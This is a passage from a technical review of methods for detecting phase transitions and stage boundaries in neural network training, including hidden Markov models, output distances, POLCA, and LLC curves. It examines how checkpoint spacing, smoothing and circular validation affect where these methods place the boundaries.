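A hidden Markov model treats a series of measurements as coming from a system that moves between a few unobserved states. Each state has its own typical values, and the next state depends only on the current one. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, applied the idea to training:

1. Train the same network 40 times with different random seeds.
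2. Calculate 14 statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their average and variance, and put them all on a common scale.
3. Fit models with different numbers of states to 80 percent of the runs.
4. Use the other runs to choose the number of states by the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes extra states.

The result is one state label per checkpoint, and a transition is a change of label.

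In one experiment, a small transformer learned to add numbers modulo 113, a task that shows grokking. The fastest runs went directly from the initial state to the state with low loss, while slower runs passed through one or two other states first. At the first transition, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the direct route and by 0.59 or 2.08 on the slower routes. The share of time spent in each state explained 97.7 percent of the variation in when the runs reached 90 percent validation accuracy.

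That figure is less impressive than it looks. If all runs are equally long and one state begins when the network generalizes, the time a run spends outside that state already gives the time of generalization. Hu and colleagues make clear that they are not forecasting this time from earlier checkpoints.

The states also don't always match known events. In the modular addition runs, the training loss fell almost to zero within the initial state, so the hidden Markov model placed no boundary at memorization. An image network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, learned smoothly, but the hidden Markov model still divided its training into a chain of states, with the weights growing at every transition. A hidden Markov model of this kind can represent steady drift only as a series of steps.

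This matters for the largest application of the method, by van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*. They analyzed ten runs at each of five sizes of Pythia, each lasting 143,000 steps. To make the sizes comparable, they fixed the number of states at five, which was close to the best number for every size. The transitions came at these average steps:

| Parameters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
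|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million | 5,000 | 38,000 | 72,000 | 108,000 |
| 31 million | 7,000 | 42,000 | 69,000 | 104,000 |
| 70 million | 6,000 | 28,000 | 58,000 | 94,000 |
| 160 million | 2,000 | 18,000 | 61,000 | 100,000 |
| 410 million, without two unstable runs | 18,000 | 35,000 | 73,000 | 114,000 |

One passage of the paper puts the second and third transitions before step 10,000, which does not fit these figures.

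For the four smaller sizes, the standard deviation between runs was at most 3,500 steps. Steady drift would produce agreement this close even if the boundaries were not real. In the 14-million-parameter model, the four states after the first transition last between 33,000 and 36,000 steps each. A hidden Markov model would cut a quantity that changes at a constant rate into roughly equal pieces like these, at about the same steps in every run.

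The method did better at identifying unusual runs. Two of the 410-million-parameter runs had loss spikes and ended with poor accuracy, and only these two returned to an earlier state. They left the usual sequence of states long before their test scores dropped. However, van der Wal and colleagues needed at least the first 120,000 steps to predict final performance reliably, which leaves little time to stop a bad run.

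### Distances between output distributions

A model's outputs can also reveal a transition without any score for right and wrong answers. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method from physics that compares the text a model produces before and after each point in training. They give every checkpoint the same prompt and sample many short continuations. For each point halfway between two checkpoints, they average the output distributions of the L checkpoints before it, which gives P, and of the L checkpoints after it, which gives Q. Their preferred distance is equal to

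D = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x)),

where the sum covers every possible continuation x. They estimate it from the samples. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no continuation in common. A transition is a local maximum of D.

The distance D is much larger for a sudden change than for each step of the same change made gradually. Suppose a model can answer only "yes" or "no". If the probability of "yes" jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 between two checkpoints, D is 0.64. If the same change takes eight equal steps, D is only 0.01 to 0.02 for each step.

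For Pythia, Arnold and colleagues used checkpoints 1,000 steps apart and sampled 1,536 ten-token continuations per prompt at each. With L = 6, the distance peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000, when the weights in one layer were also changing quickly. With L = 1 and very short prompts such as "I" or "?", it peaked near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. But each of these peaks came from a single unusual checkpoint, after which the outputs returned almost to their previous state. The researchers therefore do not count these peaks as phase transitions.

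A larger L makes the method less sensitive to unusual checkpoints but also prevents it from covering early training. With L = 6 and this spacing, the first point with six earlier checkpoints is at about step 5,500. Earlier research cited by van der Wal and colleagues found that many circuits in Pythia, including induction heads, form between steps 1,000 and 5,000.

Some peaks also moved when the prompt changed. The analyst does not have to define a correct answer, but the choice of prompt still affects which changes are visible, much as the choice of probe does.

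### Clustering examples by how their loss changes

Kangaslahti and colleagues, who showed how a smooth average loss can conceal sudden learning, also proposed a way to find the hidden events. Their method, POLCA, follows the loss on each token separately and divides its changes among different directions in parameter space:

1. At regular intervals, find the direction in which the loss curves most sharply, at right angles to the directions already chosen.
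2. For each token and each direction b, estimate how much of the change in the token's loss came from movement along b. The main term is (b · gradient of the token's loss) × (b · change in the parameters).
3. Add up these contributions over training, which gives one curve for each token and direction.
4. For each direction, group the tokens whose curves have similar shapes.

The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. Clustering the ordinary loss curves mostly separated the digit positions but did not isolate the digits that require carrying a 1. Those digits made up at most 51.4 percent of any loss-curve cluster, compared with 97.3 percent of the best POLCA cluster. In a 40-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, 22 of 26 directions had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description. One cluster, for example,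 consisted of the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence.

To date a breakthrough in a curve f, the researchers choose the step t that maximizes

[f(t + Δ) − f(t)] − [f(t) − f(t − Δ)], with Δ = 100.

The POLCA paper calls a cluster's breakthrough hidden if it happens, on average, after step 1,000, when the overall loss in the addition task levels off. By this rule, 35.5 percent of the POLCA clusters had a hidden breakthrough, and none of the clusters based on ordinary loss did.

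The rule assigns a date to every curve, however smooth, because the expression always has a maximum and the rule sets no minimum size for it. It therefore does not test whether anything sudden happened. In a run of 10,000 steps, a date picked at random would be later than step 1,000 about 90 percent of the time. The comparison with random directions is more convincing, because only 3.1 percent of the clusters from those directions passed. The directions of sharp curvature thus seem to capture late changes that random directions miss.

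The formula is meant to find the start of a breakthrough, but on a falling loss curve the expression is largest where the drop ends.

The carrying result depends less on the choice of directions, since the best cluster from random directions still contained 90.2 percent carries. Both percentages come from the best of many clusters, and the researchers had tuned the clustering settings on this task. POLCA also needs frequent checkpoints and curvature calculations that take a lot of compute, so the researchers have tried it only on small models. It produces a list of events, many of which can overlap, and does not divide training into stages.

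### Phases of deep-layer representations

Most detectors compare a network with itself at other times. Song, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A phase diagram for training and inference in language models*, instead compared each checkpoint with other networks, both trained and untrained. They fed 96 long documents through every network and recorded the vectors that represent the tokens at each layer. For each document and layer they calculated two numbers:

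u = |δ|² / √(tr C²) and d = (tr C)² / tr C².

Here δ is the difference between the document's average vector and that of the other documents, C is the covariance matrix of the vectors within the document, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A high u means that you can tell from a token's vector which document the token came from. d measures how many directions the vectors vary in, and equals k if they vary equally in k directions.

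The researchers plotted these pairs for the deeper half of the layers in 8 trained models and 156 networks with random weights in their layers. A position on the plot belongs to the "working phase" if trained models supply more than half of the 2,000 nearest points, after weighting the points to give the two groups equal influence. A checkpoint belongs to the working phase if more than half of its deep-layer points do.

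In Pythia-1.4B, the share of points in the working phase rose from almost zero at step 256 to a large majority at step 512. This model was not among the eight that defined the region, so the boundary was not fitted to it. Over the same interval, a separate measure, the tendency of a document's point to keep moving in the same direction from layer to layer, fell from strong to about zero.

The rule failed at step 0, where 89 percent of the untrained network's points were in the working phase. Song and colleagues assigned this checkpoint to the other phase by hand, because its points were only passing through the region as they moved steadily across the plot from layer to layer.

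It is also unclear how sudden the change was, since Pythia's developers released no checkpoint between steps 256 and 512. Both steps, at about 0.5 and 1.1 billion tokens, come before the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form. Because the method has only two phases, it cannot mark when induction heads form or any other change within the working phase.

### Counting jumps in class separability

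The simplest of these detectors counts large changes in one measurement. Jithendrakumar (2026), in *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training-Time Predictor of Test Accuracy in ResNets*, took image networks with 18, 50 and 101 layers that had already learned from ImageNet and trained them further on smaller collections. The measurement is class separability, the share of the variation in a layer's outputs that lies between classes of images:

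separability = between-class variation / (within-class variation + between-class variation).

A transition occurs whenever this number, in at least one of four parts of the network, has changed by more than 5 percent of its starting value since the previous measurement.

Runs with more transitions had lower test accuracy, but most of this reflects the difference between small and large networks. The correlation was −0.84 across 30 runs on CIFAR-10 and −0.87 across 15 runs on CIFAR-100. In these runs, the 18-layer network averaged fewer than one transition per run and the larger networks about eight. When Jithendrakumar controlled for which network each run used, the correlations were +0.04 and −0.26, neither significantly different from zero.

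The word "transition" is also misleading here. Training lasted 50 epochs (passes through the data), with a measurement every five, so a run could have at most about ten transitions. The larger networks came close to this limit, so they changed during almost every interval. If separability rose steadily by 1.1 percent of its starting value per epoch, measuring every five epochs would give a transition each time, while measuring every epoch would give none. Other thresholds could also change the counts, but the saved records do not contain the separability curves needed to test them.

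### One change, several definitions

Suppose the probability that a model gives a particular answer is 1 until step 4,000, falls steadily to 0 by step 6,000 and then stays there. The analyst has a checkpoint every 400 steps. The table shows the result of applying each detector's rule directly to this probability.

| Detector | What counts as a transition | Result in the example | Main choices left to the analyst |
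|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Markov model | A change of state | Probably near 4,000 and 6,000, with three states | Statistics, number of states |
| Output distance | A local maximum of the distance | 4,200 and 5,800 if L = 1, but only 5,000 if L = 5 | Prompts, distance, L |
| Loss-change clustering | The maximum of the dating formula | 6,000 | Directions, cluster size, Δ, cutoff for "hidden" |
| Deep-layer phase | A share passes one half | Between 4,800 and 5,200 | Reference networks, the two measures, threshold |
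| Separability jumps | A change of more than 5 percent since the last measurement | Five transitions, from 4,400 to 6,000 | Layers, measurement interval, threshold |

The plateau rule for LLC curves would put no boundary inside the fall, because it looks for pauses.

The published dates for Pythia are just as far apart. The deep-layer method places its only boundary before step 512, the hidden Markov model places most of its boundaries after step 18,000, and the output distance has a late peak near step 80,000. The studies used different model sizes, so these results do not directly contradict one another. The methods also tend to find boundaries in different periods. A comparison with untrained networks is likely to find a boundary early, when a network first starts to resemble a trained one. The hidden Markov model gives every checkpoint equal weight, and 143 of the 154 Pythia checkpoints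 come from step 1,000 or later.

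## Checkpoint spacing, smoothing and tolerance

Different detectors place boundaries at different steps, and one detector can give different boundaries for the same run. The plateaus that Hoogland and colleagues find in an LLC curve depend on the checkpoint spacing, the smoothing, the time variable and the tolerance. In describing the procedure, they call the smoothing light and the tolerance small but give no number for either.

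### Checkpoint spacing

Hoogland and colleagues saved the language model every 10 steps but ran most of their analysis on one checkpoint every 100 steps. The published LLC curve probably uses the 100-step spacing too, which would give it 500 points over the 50,000 training steps. Training took about 6 GPU-hours. If a sampling step takes as much compute as a training step, 4,000 sampling steps for each of 500 checkpoints would take about 240 GPU-hours, close to the reported 200, while 5,000 checkpoints would take 2,400. About 20 of the 500 points are in LM3, the short stage between steps 6,500 and 8,500 in which the LLC falls by 1.57.

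Checkpoints at powers of two would leave one point in LM3, at step 8,192. Suppose the LLC changes at a constant rate per unit of log t within each stage. Its increase since step 900 would then be 9.4 at step 2,048, 17.2 at step 4,096, 21.1 at step 8,192 and 29.1 at step 16,384. The LLC would rise by about 8, 4 and 8 over these three doublings, so the analyst would never see it fall. Without smoothing, the slower middle rise has a slope of 5.6 per unit of log t, and the algorithm would place one boundary there only if the tolerance were above 5.6.

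Even wider spacing can be reasonable for a first look at roughly when an ability appears. On a course page, the Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, recommends 8 to 15 checkpoints at steps such as 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000. This takes little compute, but it puts no checkpoint inside LM3.

Spacing also limits how precisely an analyst can date a boundary that does show up. Suppose the estimates have no error. If the curve has a single peak, the true maximum can be anywhere between the checkpoint before the highest estimate and the checkpoint after it, a range of two gaps. A pause between two rises is harder to date because the analyst can only compare average slopes over whole gaps. The slowest point may lie in the gap with the lowest average slope or in either neighboring gap, a range of three gaps.

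The table applies these rules to the language model's boundaries. The middle schedule saves checkpoints at powers of two up to step 512 and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000.

| Published boundary | Every 100 steps | Powers of two, then every 1,000 steps | Powers of two only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 (pause) | 800–1,100 | 256–2,000 | 256–2,048 |
| 6,500 (maximum) | 6,400–6,600 | 6,000–8,000 | not visible as a maximum |
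| 8,500 (minimum) | 8,400–8,600 | 7,000–9,000 | not visible as a minimum |
| 17,000 (pause) | 16,900–17,200 | 16,000–19,000 | not visible |

Some of these ranges could shift by one gap, depending on the exact shape of the curve. The middle schedule still shows LM3, but barely. Assuming the same constant rates as before, the highest estimate is at step 7,000 and the lowest at step 8,000, and the measured fall is about 0.8, half its true size. The boundary at step 17,000 disappears from the last column because a pause needs a faster rise on both sides, and only one power of two lies between step 17,000 and the end of training.

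An analyst needs at least two checkpoints inside a fall to be sure of seeing it. For LM3, evenly spaced checkpoints can be at most 1,000 steps apart, which takes 50 for the whole run. Logarithmically spaced checkpoints can be at most 14 percent apart, which takes about 80. Even spacing needs fewer checkpoints for this stage, but the untrained model would be the only checkpoint before the boundary at step 900.

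More checkpoints help only if the estimates are precise enough, as Hoogland and colleagues also point out. An LLC curve is almost flat near its maximum, so a small error can shift the apparent maximum by many steps. If the LLC's fall in LM3 followed half a cosine wave, the first drop of 0.5 would take about 760 steps. With errors of about 0.5, an analyst could not date the maximum to within 100 steps from single estimates, however closely spaced the checkpoints were.

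### Spacing and principal components

In essential dynamics, wide checkpoint spacing can make a gradual bend look like a corner. Suppose a path turns steadily through 90 degrees over 2,000 steps. With a checkpoint every 100 steps, a line through the points changes direction by about 4.5 degrees at each one. With a checkpoint every 4,000 steps, nearly the whole turn can appear at a single point. Hoogland and colleagues attribute Olsson and colleagues' sharp point near step 7,000 to wide spacing. They also warn that logarithmic spacing can create false corners because it leaves long gaps late in training.

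Carroll and colleagues showed that uneven spacing also changes the principal components themselves. The effect could be large for the regression transformer. Its LLC was estimated at 190 checkpoints, some of them logarithmically spaced. If those start at step 1, roughly 40 percent of the 190 fall in the first 40,000 steps, compared with 8 percent of the 5,000 evenly spaced checkpoints used for essential dynamics. PCA on the smaller set would therefore give early training about five times as much influence.

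Spacing checkpoints evenly also determines how much weight each stage gets. LR1, the stage that ends at step 1,000, gets only 10 of the 5,000 points, so it has almost no influence on the components. An analyst can correct for the schedule by weighting each checkpoint by the length of training it represents, but must still choose whether to measure that length in steps or log steps.

### Smoothing

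Too much smoothing removes real turns. Take again the curve 10x³ − x, with x = log(t/10,000), which dips by 0.24 between steps 8,300 and 12,000. Smoothing it with a Gaussian kernel, which averages nearby points with weights shaped like a bell curve, gives another simple curve. If the kernel has standard deviation s in units of x, the result is

10x³ + (30s² − 1)x.

- If s = 0.1, or about 1,000 steps near step 10,000, the dip shrinks to 0.14. The curve still has two boundaries.
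- If s = 0.2, the dip is gone, and the lowest slope is 0.2. The algorithm finds one boundary if the tolerance is above 0.2 and none if it is lower.
- If s = 0.3, the lowest slope is 1.7, and the boundary disappears for any tolerance below that.

In any cubic curve, the dip vanishes when the kernel's standard deviation reaches half the distance between the maximum and the minimum. If LM3 had this shape, a standard deviation of about 1,000 steps would erase the dip. A standard deviation of 500 steps would keep the dip but move each boundary inward by about 130 steps. Hoogland and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, which does not smooth in exactly the same way but can also flatten a short dip.

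With too little smoothing, random errors create false turns in the curve. Around step 200,000, the regression transformer's checkpoints are about 5,000 steps apart, or 0.025 in log t. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 4.2 and neighboring estimates have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between two neighbors has an error of 1.9, and the slope between them has an error of about 77. The true slope in this part of training averages only −47, so the unsmoothed slope would often have the wrong sign. An analyst has to smooth this curve, and the right amount depends on how large the errors are and how short the real changes are.

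Smoothing may also distort the forms found by essential dynamics. Hoogland and colleagues smoothed the regression transformer's path with a Gaussian kernel whose standard deviation grew from 15 in LR1 to 60 halfway through LR2. They do not give the unit, but it is unlikely to be training steps, because a kernel of 15 steps has no effect on checkpoints 100 steps apart. If the unit is one checkpoint, the standard deviation is at least 1,500 steps. The form at step 2,500 has a range of influence of only 800 steps, so smoothing could have strongly changed the curve there. The later forms have ranges of 10,000 steps or more, so smoothing affects them less.

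### Steps or log steps

Using log t instead of t doesn't move the points where a smooth curve's slope is zero, but it changes which shallow slopes count as flat. A slope of 1 per unit of log t corresponds to 0.0011 per step at step 900 but only 0.00006 at step 17,000.

A tolerance of 0.001 per step is strict at step 900, where it is equivalent to 0.9 per unit of log t. At step 17,000 it is equivalent to 17, which is more than the average slope of 12 in LM4. All of LM5 would then count as nearly flat unless the curve had a steep local rise, and any small slowdown in LM5 could be marked as a boundary.

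The choice of time axis can also move a boundary. The curve 10x³ + 4x, again with x = log(t/10,000), rises throughout. Its slope with respect to log t is lowest at step 10,000, but its slope per step is lowest at about step 10,700. Between these two points, the slope with respect to log t increases, but the slope per step keeps falling because each successive step covers a smaller change in log t.

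Smoothing over a different variable can move even exact zeros. A kernel 1,000 steps wide would blur all of LM1 and hardly affect LM5. A kernel with a width of 0.1 in log t covers about 90 steps at step 900 and 1,700 at step 17,000. Analysts therefore have to report which variable they used for smoothing and which they used for the slope.

### Tolerance and additional stages

In the 2024 preprint, Hoogland and colleagues also tried a higher tolerance for the regression transformer. They found four more candidate boundaries, which would raise the number of stages from five to nine:

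| Candidate | Stage it would divide | Other changes near it |
|---|---|---|
| 7,500 | LR2 | In-context learning is emerging, but the large-input probe turns earlier, at about step 4,000 |
| 23,000 | LR2 | The score for later problems levels off, and curvature starts to fall at about step 20,000 |
| 80,000 | LR3 | Predictions for extreme inputs stop moving toward zero |
| 220,000 | LR4 | The collapse of normalization weights has spread to earlier layers, and the learning rate peaks at step 250,000 |

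Step 23,000 has the best support because the LLC now agrees with the curvature and the model's behavior. The evidence for step 220,000 is weaker, since the weights collapse over a long period and the learning rate is another possible explanation.

The preprint also cites the forms as support for some of the finer stages, but all of the forms occur inside those stages rather than at the new boundaries. Elsewhere the preprint treats a form as support for a boundary when the form lies near the end of a stage. A form in the middle of a stage is weak evidence of where the stage ends, and with enough stages every form will be inside one.

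The preprint's list of finer stages also calls step 126,000 a plateau and step 320,000 a near-plateau. These labels are puzzling because step 320,000 is a minimum, where the slope must be zero, while step 126,000 is a pause between two falls.

The language model has a similar problem in LM5. Hoogland and colleagues note that this stage may divide further, but they draw no conclusion because the LLC estimates are noisy late in training. When they trained five language models with different random seeds, LM1 to LM4 appeared in all five, and LM5 was subdivided in three of them.

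The LLC rises so slowly in LM5, with an average slope of 1.6 per unit of log t, that very small errors could produce such a division. A ripple with a period of 0.5 units of log t, for example from step 20,000 to step 33,000, would bring the slope to zero if it moved the curve up and down by 0.13, which corresponds to 0.006 nats of average loss in the sampler. In LM2, where the curve rises much faster, the ripple would have to be seven times as large. Lowering the tolerance does not help, since a slightly larger ripple makes the curve fall and creates boundaries at any tolerance.

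A fixed tolerance is also much stricter in some models than in others. A tolerance of 5 would be 12 percent of the average slope in LR2 but three times the average slope in LM5. The size of the estimates also depends on the sampler settings. An analyst could instead set the tolerance as a fraction of the typical slope in a run. This would make the rule easier to compare across models, but the analyst would still have to choose the fraction.

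### Saving more checkpoints where they matter

An analyst rarely knows in advance where to put closely spaced checkpoints. One solution is to train the network twice, first to find candidate boundaries and then to save more checkpoints around them.

Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, demonstrated the technique on a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 97. In the first pass, he saved no checkpoints but recorded the loss, accuracy, overall size of the weights and a hash of the model every 100 steps. A hash is a short code calculated from the parameters, and it almost always changes if they change even slightly. Truong then chose the steps to keep, repeated each run from its original random seed and saved the model only at those steps. At each one, the program compared the hash, training loss and size of the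 weights with the first pass and stopped if anything differed. The main group of 20 runs, each 30,000 steps long, produced 145 checkpoints.

He chose the steps to cover a range of weight sizes and training losses, not to date stage boundaries. His experiment shows that exact reruns are practical for a small network, but he did not test whether they help date stages better.

The second run has to match the first exactly, or the new checkpoints belong to a different training run. Setting the same random seed may not be enough, because a GPU can add numbers in a different order each time and round them differently. Truong therefore required deterministic calculations throughout. He also cites earlier experiments in which small disturbances of the weights had much larger effects early in training than later. An inexact rerun is therefore especially likely to affect early boundaries, such as the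 one at step 900.

An analyst can also restart from a checkpoint just before the period of interest, which avoids repeating the whole run. The checkpoint must include the optimizer's internal state, and the batches must arrive in the original order. Truong used such restarts for another part of his study.

For the language model, a rerun would take much less compute than estimating the LLC at every possible checkpoint. Suppose a first scan uses 60 checkpoints, 10 before step 1,000 and 50 after it, and the analyst then adds 20 around each of four candidate boundaries. Sampling at these 140 checkpoints would take about 67 GPU-hours, plus 6 for the second training run, compared with about 240 for all 500. The main risk is that the first scan misses a short stage. A high tolerance during this scan would help, because a dip between widely spaced checkpoints may look like a slower rise.

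### Reporting intervals

Once the estimates exist, repeating the detection with other settings takes almost no computation. The complete procedure could look like this:

1. Estimate the LLC at widely spaced checkpoints over the whole run, and mark candidates with a high tolerance.
2. Rerun training exactly, save more checkpoints around each candidate and estimate the LLC there.
3. Repeat the estimates with several sampler seeds.
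4. Run the detector with every combination of several spacings, smoothing widths and tolerances, using both t and log t. Three values for each of the first three settings give 54 combinations.
5. Match the results by type and order, so that a maximum in one result corresponds to a maximum in another.
6. For each boundary, report the range of steps and the share of combinations that found it. Extend the range if the checkpoint spacing allows a wider one.

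Suppose a maximum appears between steps 6,100 and 6,900 under all 54 combinations of settings, but a pause appears between steps 15,000 and 19,000 under only 30 of them. The maximum is then robust to the settings, while the pause depends on them. The fraction 30/54 is not the probability that the pause is real, because the analyst chose the settings and could raise the fraction by adding higher tolerances.

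Judging by Wang and colleagues' recalculated curves, the start of the LM3 stage is uncertain by at least 1,000 steps and its end by at least 500. Reports that give these rough estimates should also note that LM3 appears under only some settings.

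## Circularity and independent validation

A boundary can stay in the same place under many settings without marking anything important in the network's development. Hoogland and colleagues therefore looked for changes in behavior and internal structure that fit their LLC boundaries, and found several. How strongly these changes support the boundaries depends on whether the evidence could have contradicted them.

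Researchers can seem to confirm a division of training into stages without independent evidence in three ways. They may look for probes once they know where the boundaries are, adjust the settings until the stages make sense, or compare measurements that move together only because they all come from the same weights.

### Probes chosen after the boundaries

Hoogland and colleagues state that they first divided training with the LLC curve and then, to validate the division, set out to "search for concomitant changes". With a free choice of probes, such a search often succeeds by chance. Suppose a researcher tries 20 unrelated measurements on the language model, and each changes at a random step, spread evenly on a log scale between steps 100 and 50,000. If a change within a factor of 1.2 of a boundary counts as a match, any one boundary has about a 70 percent chance of at least one match.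 Five probes, each with four rules for dating its change, would give 20 dates, although these would not be fully independent.

Long stages make matches even easier. Stage LR2 takes up 43 percent of the regression run on a log scale from step 100, so a change placed at random on that scale would fall inside it almost half the time. Because the stages cover the whole run, every change falls inside one of them.

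A stricter test is whether changes begin or end at the boundaries, and the results are mixed. The bigram score reaches its minimum near step 900, and the language model starts to depend on its positional embedding at about the same time. But the previous-token scores keep rising through the boundary at step 8,500, and the regression transformer's score for later problems levels off near step 23,000, in the middle of LR2.

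Few results could have counted against the division into stages. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant changes in LM5 and point out that their metrics may have missed some. They also say that some changes may be too small to show up in the LLC curve. Both remarks are reasonable, but if we accept them, we can't reject the division because a stage has no detected change or because a change occurs without a stage boundary.

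This problem affects the induction probes least. Olsson and colleagues had already defined the in-context learning score and the prefix-matching score in 2022, so nobody could have designed them to fit these boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues had more freedom with the n-gram score, which they defined themselves.

### Settings chosen because the stages make sense

The plateau detector runs automatically, so an analyst cannot adjust individual boundaries but can still choose the combination of settings that gives the most convincing stages.

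Suppose a pause can appear anywhere between steps 15,000 and 19,000, depending on the smoothing, and the analyst knows the induction circuit is in place by step 17,000. Choosing the smoothing that puts the pause at 17,000 then guarantees that the pause agrees with the circuit's timing. An analyst can do this without meaning to mislead, for example by adjusting the smoothing until the result looks right.

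In the preprint, Hoogland and colleagues justify their method by showing that its stages "make sense" in light of other measurements. This argument works only if those measurements played no part in the choice of settings. Nothing suggests they did, but the researchers do not explain how they chose the smoothing and tolerance. The sampler settings raise less concern because the researchers chose them mainly to make the chains stable, a criterion unrelated to where the stages fall.

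The preprint's treatment of forms is similarly flexible. If a form can support either a boundary or a finer stage, depending on its date, then no date can count against the division into stages.

### Measurements from the same weights

The LLC, the outputs and the probe results all come from the same checkpoints. If the optimizer barely moved the parameters for 1,000 steps, all three would level off together. The detector would mark a plateau and the other measurements would seem to confirm it, although no stage of learning had ended.

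Truong measured how much such quantities can overlap. For 216 checkpoints of a small transformer learning modular addition, he calculated 15 descriptors of the weights, internal representations and optimizer behavior. He tried to predict each descriptor from three ordinary quantities (the overall size of the weights, the training loss and the test loss). In runs left out of the fit, these three explained about 90 percent of the variation in a typical descriptor. Two descriptors could therefore agree closely over training because both follow the loss.

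His next experiment shows how this overlap can mislead. He tripled the weight decay for 200 steps from each checkpoint and measured how much this changed the test loss 500 steps after the checkpoint. He then tested whether the descriptors could help find checkpoints in other runs that would respond the same way. Adding the descriptors to the three ordinary quantities reduced the mismatch in responses by 16.1 percent.

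To test whether this gain was real, Truong made placebo descriptors by keeping the part of each descriptor that the loss and weight size could predict and swapping the rest between runs. The median gain with the placebos was 12.9 percent, and 30 of 100 did at least as well as the real descriptors. Most of the apparent gain therefore did not depend on the information that the descriptors add to loss and weight size.

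The same test would also be useful for the LLC, since its agreement with the probes may also come from a shared dependence on the loss and the size of the weights. Hoogland and colleagues plot the weight size and its slope beside the LLC curve but do not discuss whether weight size alone would give the same boundaries, which could be checked without new sampling.

### The reply that the LLC needs no prior knowledge

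Hoogland and colleagues answer part of the circularity objection by comparing the LLC with progress measures. A progress measure is a number that tracks the formation of one mechanism, and researchers usually design it after learning how the finished mechanism works. The LLC requires no such knowledge. Hoogland and colleagues write in the preprint that the final probes "depend on knowing that the stage exists and some of its content", whereas the LLC can reveal a stage that nobody expected. In a later version, they call the LLC an "unsupervised" alternative.

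The sampler receives no information about bigrams, token positions or induction heads, which is a good answer to the charge that the boundaries merely restate the probes. The LLC can also draw attention to steps that a researcher looking only at the loss would have little reason to examine. In the regression transformer, it falls by 56.4 during LR3 and LR4, when the loss hardly changes but many normalization weights collapse.

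But the reply concerns how the method finds a boundary, and most of the circularity comes later, when researchers decide what the boundary means. They still choose the probes after seeing the LLC curve, and they can still adjust the smoothing and tolerance. The LLC is also computed from the same weights as the other measurements. Hoogland and colleagues themselves say that a change detected through degeneracy has to be interpreted.

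### How closely the forms match the boundaries

The preprint uses the forms found with essential dynamics to support five LLC boundaries. The gap factor in the table is the later of the two steps divided by the earlier.

| Model | LLC boundary | Form | Gap in steps | Gap factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 6,500 | 7,000 | 500 | 1.08 |
| Language model | 17,000 | 17,700 | 700 | 1.04 |
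| Regression transformer | 1,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 | 2.50 |
| Regression transformer | 40,000 | 34,500 | 5,500 | 1.16 |
| Regression transformer | 126,000 | 106,100 | 19,900 | 1.19 |
| Regression transformer | none | 168,900 | – | – |

The preprint's table lists the last form under LR4, but that stage ends at step 320,000, about 151,000 steps after the form. No form is near the boundaries at steps 900, 8,500 or 320,000.

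Hoogland and colleagues do not say how close a form must be to a boundary to count as support, or estimate how often random dates would match equally well. A new, rough estimate can be made by replacing the forms with random dates, spread evenly on a log scale from step 100 to the end of training, and measuring the distance from each date to the nearest boundary.

In the language model, a random date falls within a factor of 1.08 of one of the four boundaries about 9.5 percent of the time, and two random dates both do so only 0.9 percent of the time. The researchers did not analyze forms in the last stage, so a narrower range of dates may be fairer. If the dates are drawn from between steps 1,000 and 20,000, the chance that both fall this close to a boundary rises to 2.2 percent. The language model's agreement is therefore unlikely to be a coincidence.

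For the regression transformer, it is quite plausible that the forms match the boundaries by chance. Two of the four forms lie within a factor of 1.19 of a boundary, and at least two of four random steps would be this close about 12 percent of the time. The match between steps 1,000 and 2,500 adds almost no evidence, because 62 percent of random steps fall within a factor of 2.5 of some boundary. If the form at step 168,900 also counted as a match for the boundary at step 126,000, three of the four forms would lie within a factor of 1.34, which happens by chance about 7 percent of the time.

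Even the language model's result excludes only one explanation. That result depends on the forms having had fixed dates before anyone compared them with the boundaries, but the researchers looked for forms after placing the boundaries and read them off plots. The form at step 7,000 also has a range of influence from 6,500 to 10,000, which includes two boundaries.

Even if the two methods are unlikely to agree by chance, they may not have found the same developmental event. Both depend on how fast the network changes, and a random walk with shrinking steps can also turn near step 7,000.

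### Repeating the runs with other seeds

The preprint showed LLC results from a single run of the language model. Hoogland and colleagues later trained five models per setting, each with a different initialization and order of training data. All five regression transformers went through LR1 to LR5. The language models were just as consistent through LM4, but LM5 varied.

These results show that the boundaries at steps 900 to 17,000 do not depend on a single run. Five runs are still few, however, and a stage that appears in only 55 percent of runs would appear in all five about 5 percent of the time. This is a serious possibility for LM3, which was absent from some of Wang and colleagues' three additional runs.

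Repetition shows that a boundary is stable, but not what it means. The five regression runs share the same task, architecture, learning-rate schedule and detection procedure. If the learning-rate change at step 250,000 produced a turn in the LLC curve, the turn would appear in every run. Sampler bias would also repeat across runs, as would a boundary created by the choice of smoothing.

A result is stronger if it also holds in a different set-up. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* reports a fall in the LLC at a similar point in training to the one in the regression transformer of Hoogland and colleagues. Its models are about 50 times larger, their architecture differs somewhat, and the researchers used different sampler settings. The fall is therefore less likely to be an accident of one model or one calibration. However, the task is nearly the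 same, and some researchers worked on both studies.

Comparing seeds can also help test what a boundary marks, if its date differs between runs. If the induction circuit forms late in some runs, a boundary that marks its completion should be late in those runs too. Hoogland and colleagues report that the regression stages varied very little between seeds, which is evidence that the stages are stable but leaves little variation for testing the link.

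### Suppressing a transition

The best way to learn whether one change depends on another is to prevent the first. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023), in *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, did this with BERT, a language model that learns to fill in missing words. (This is a different group from the one that studied the toy model of superposition.)

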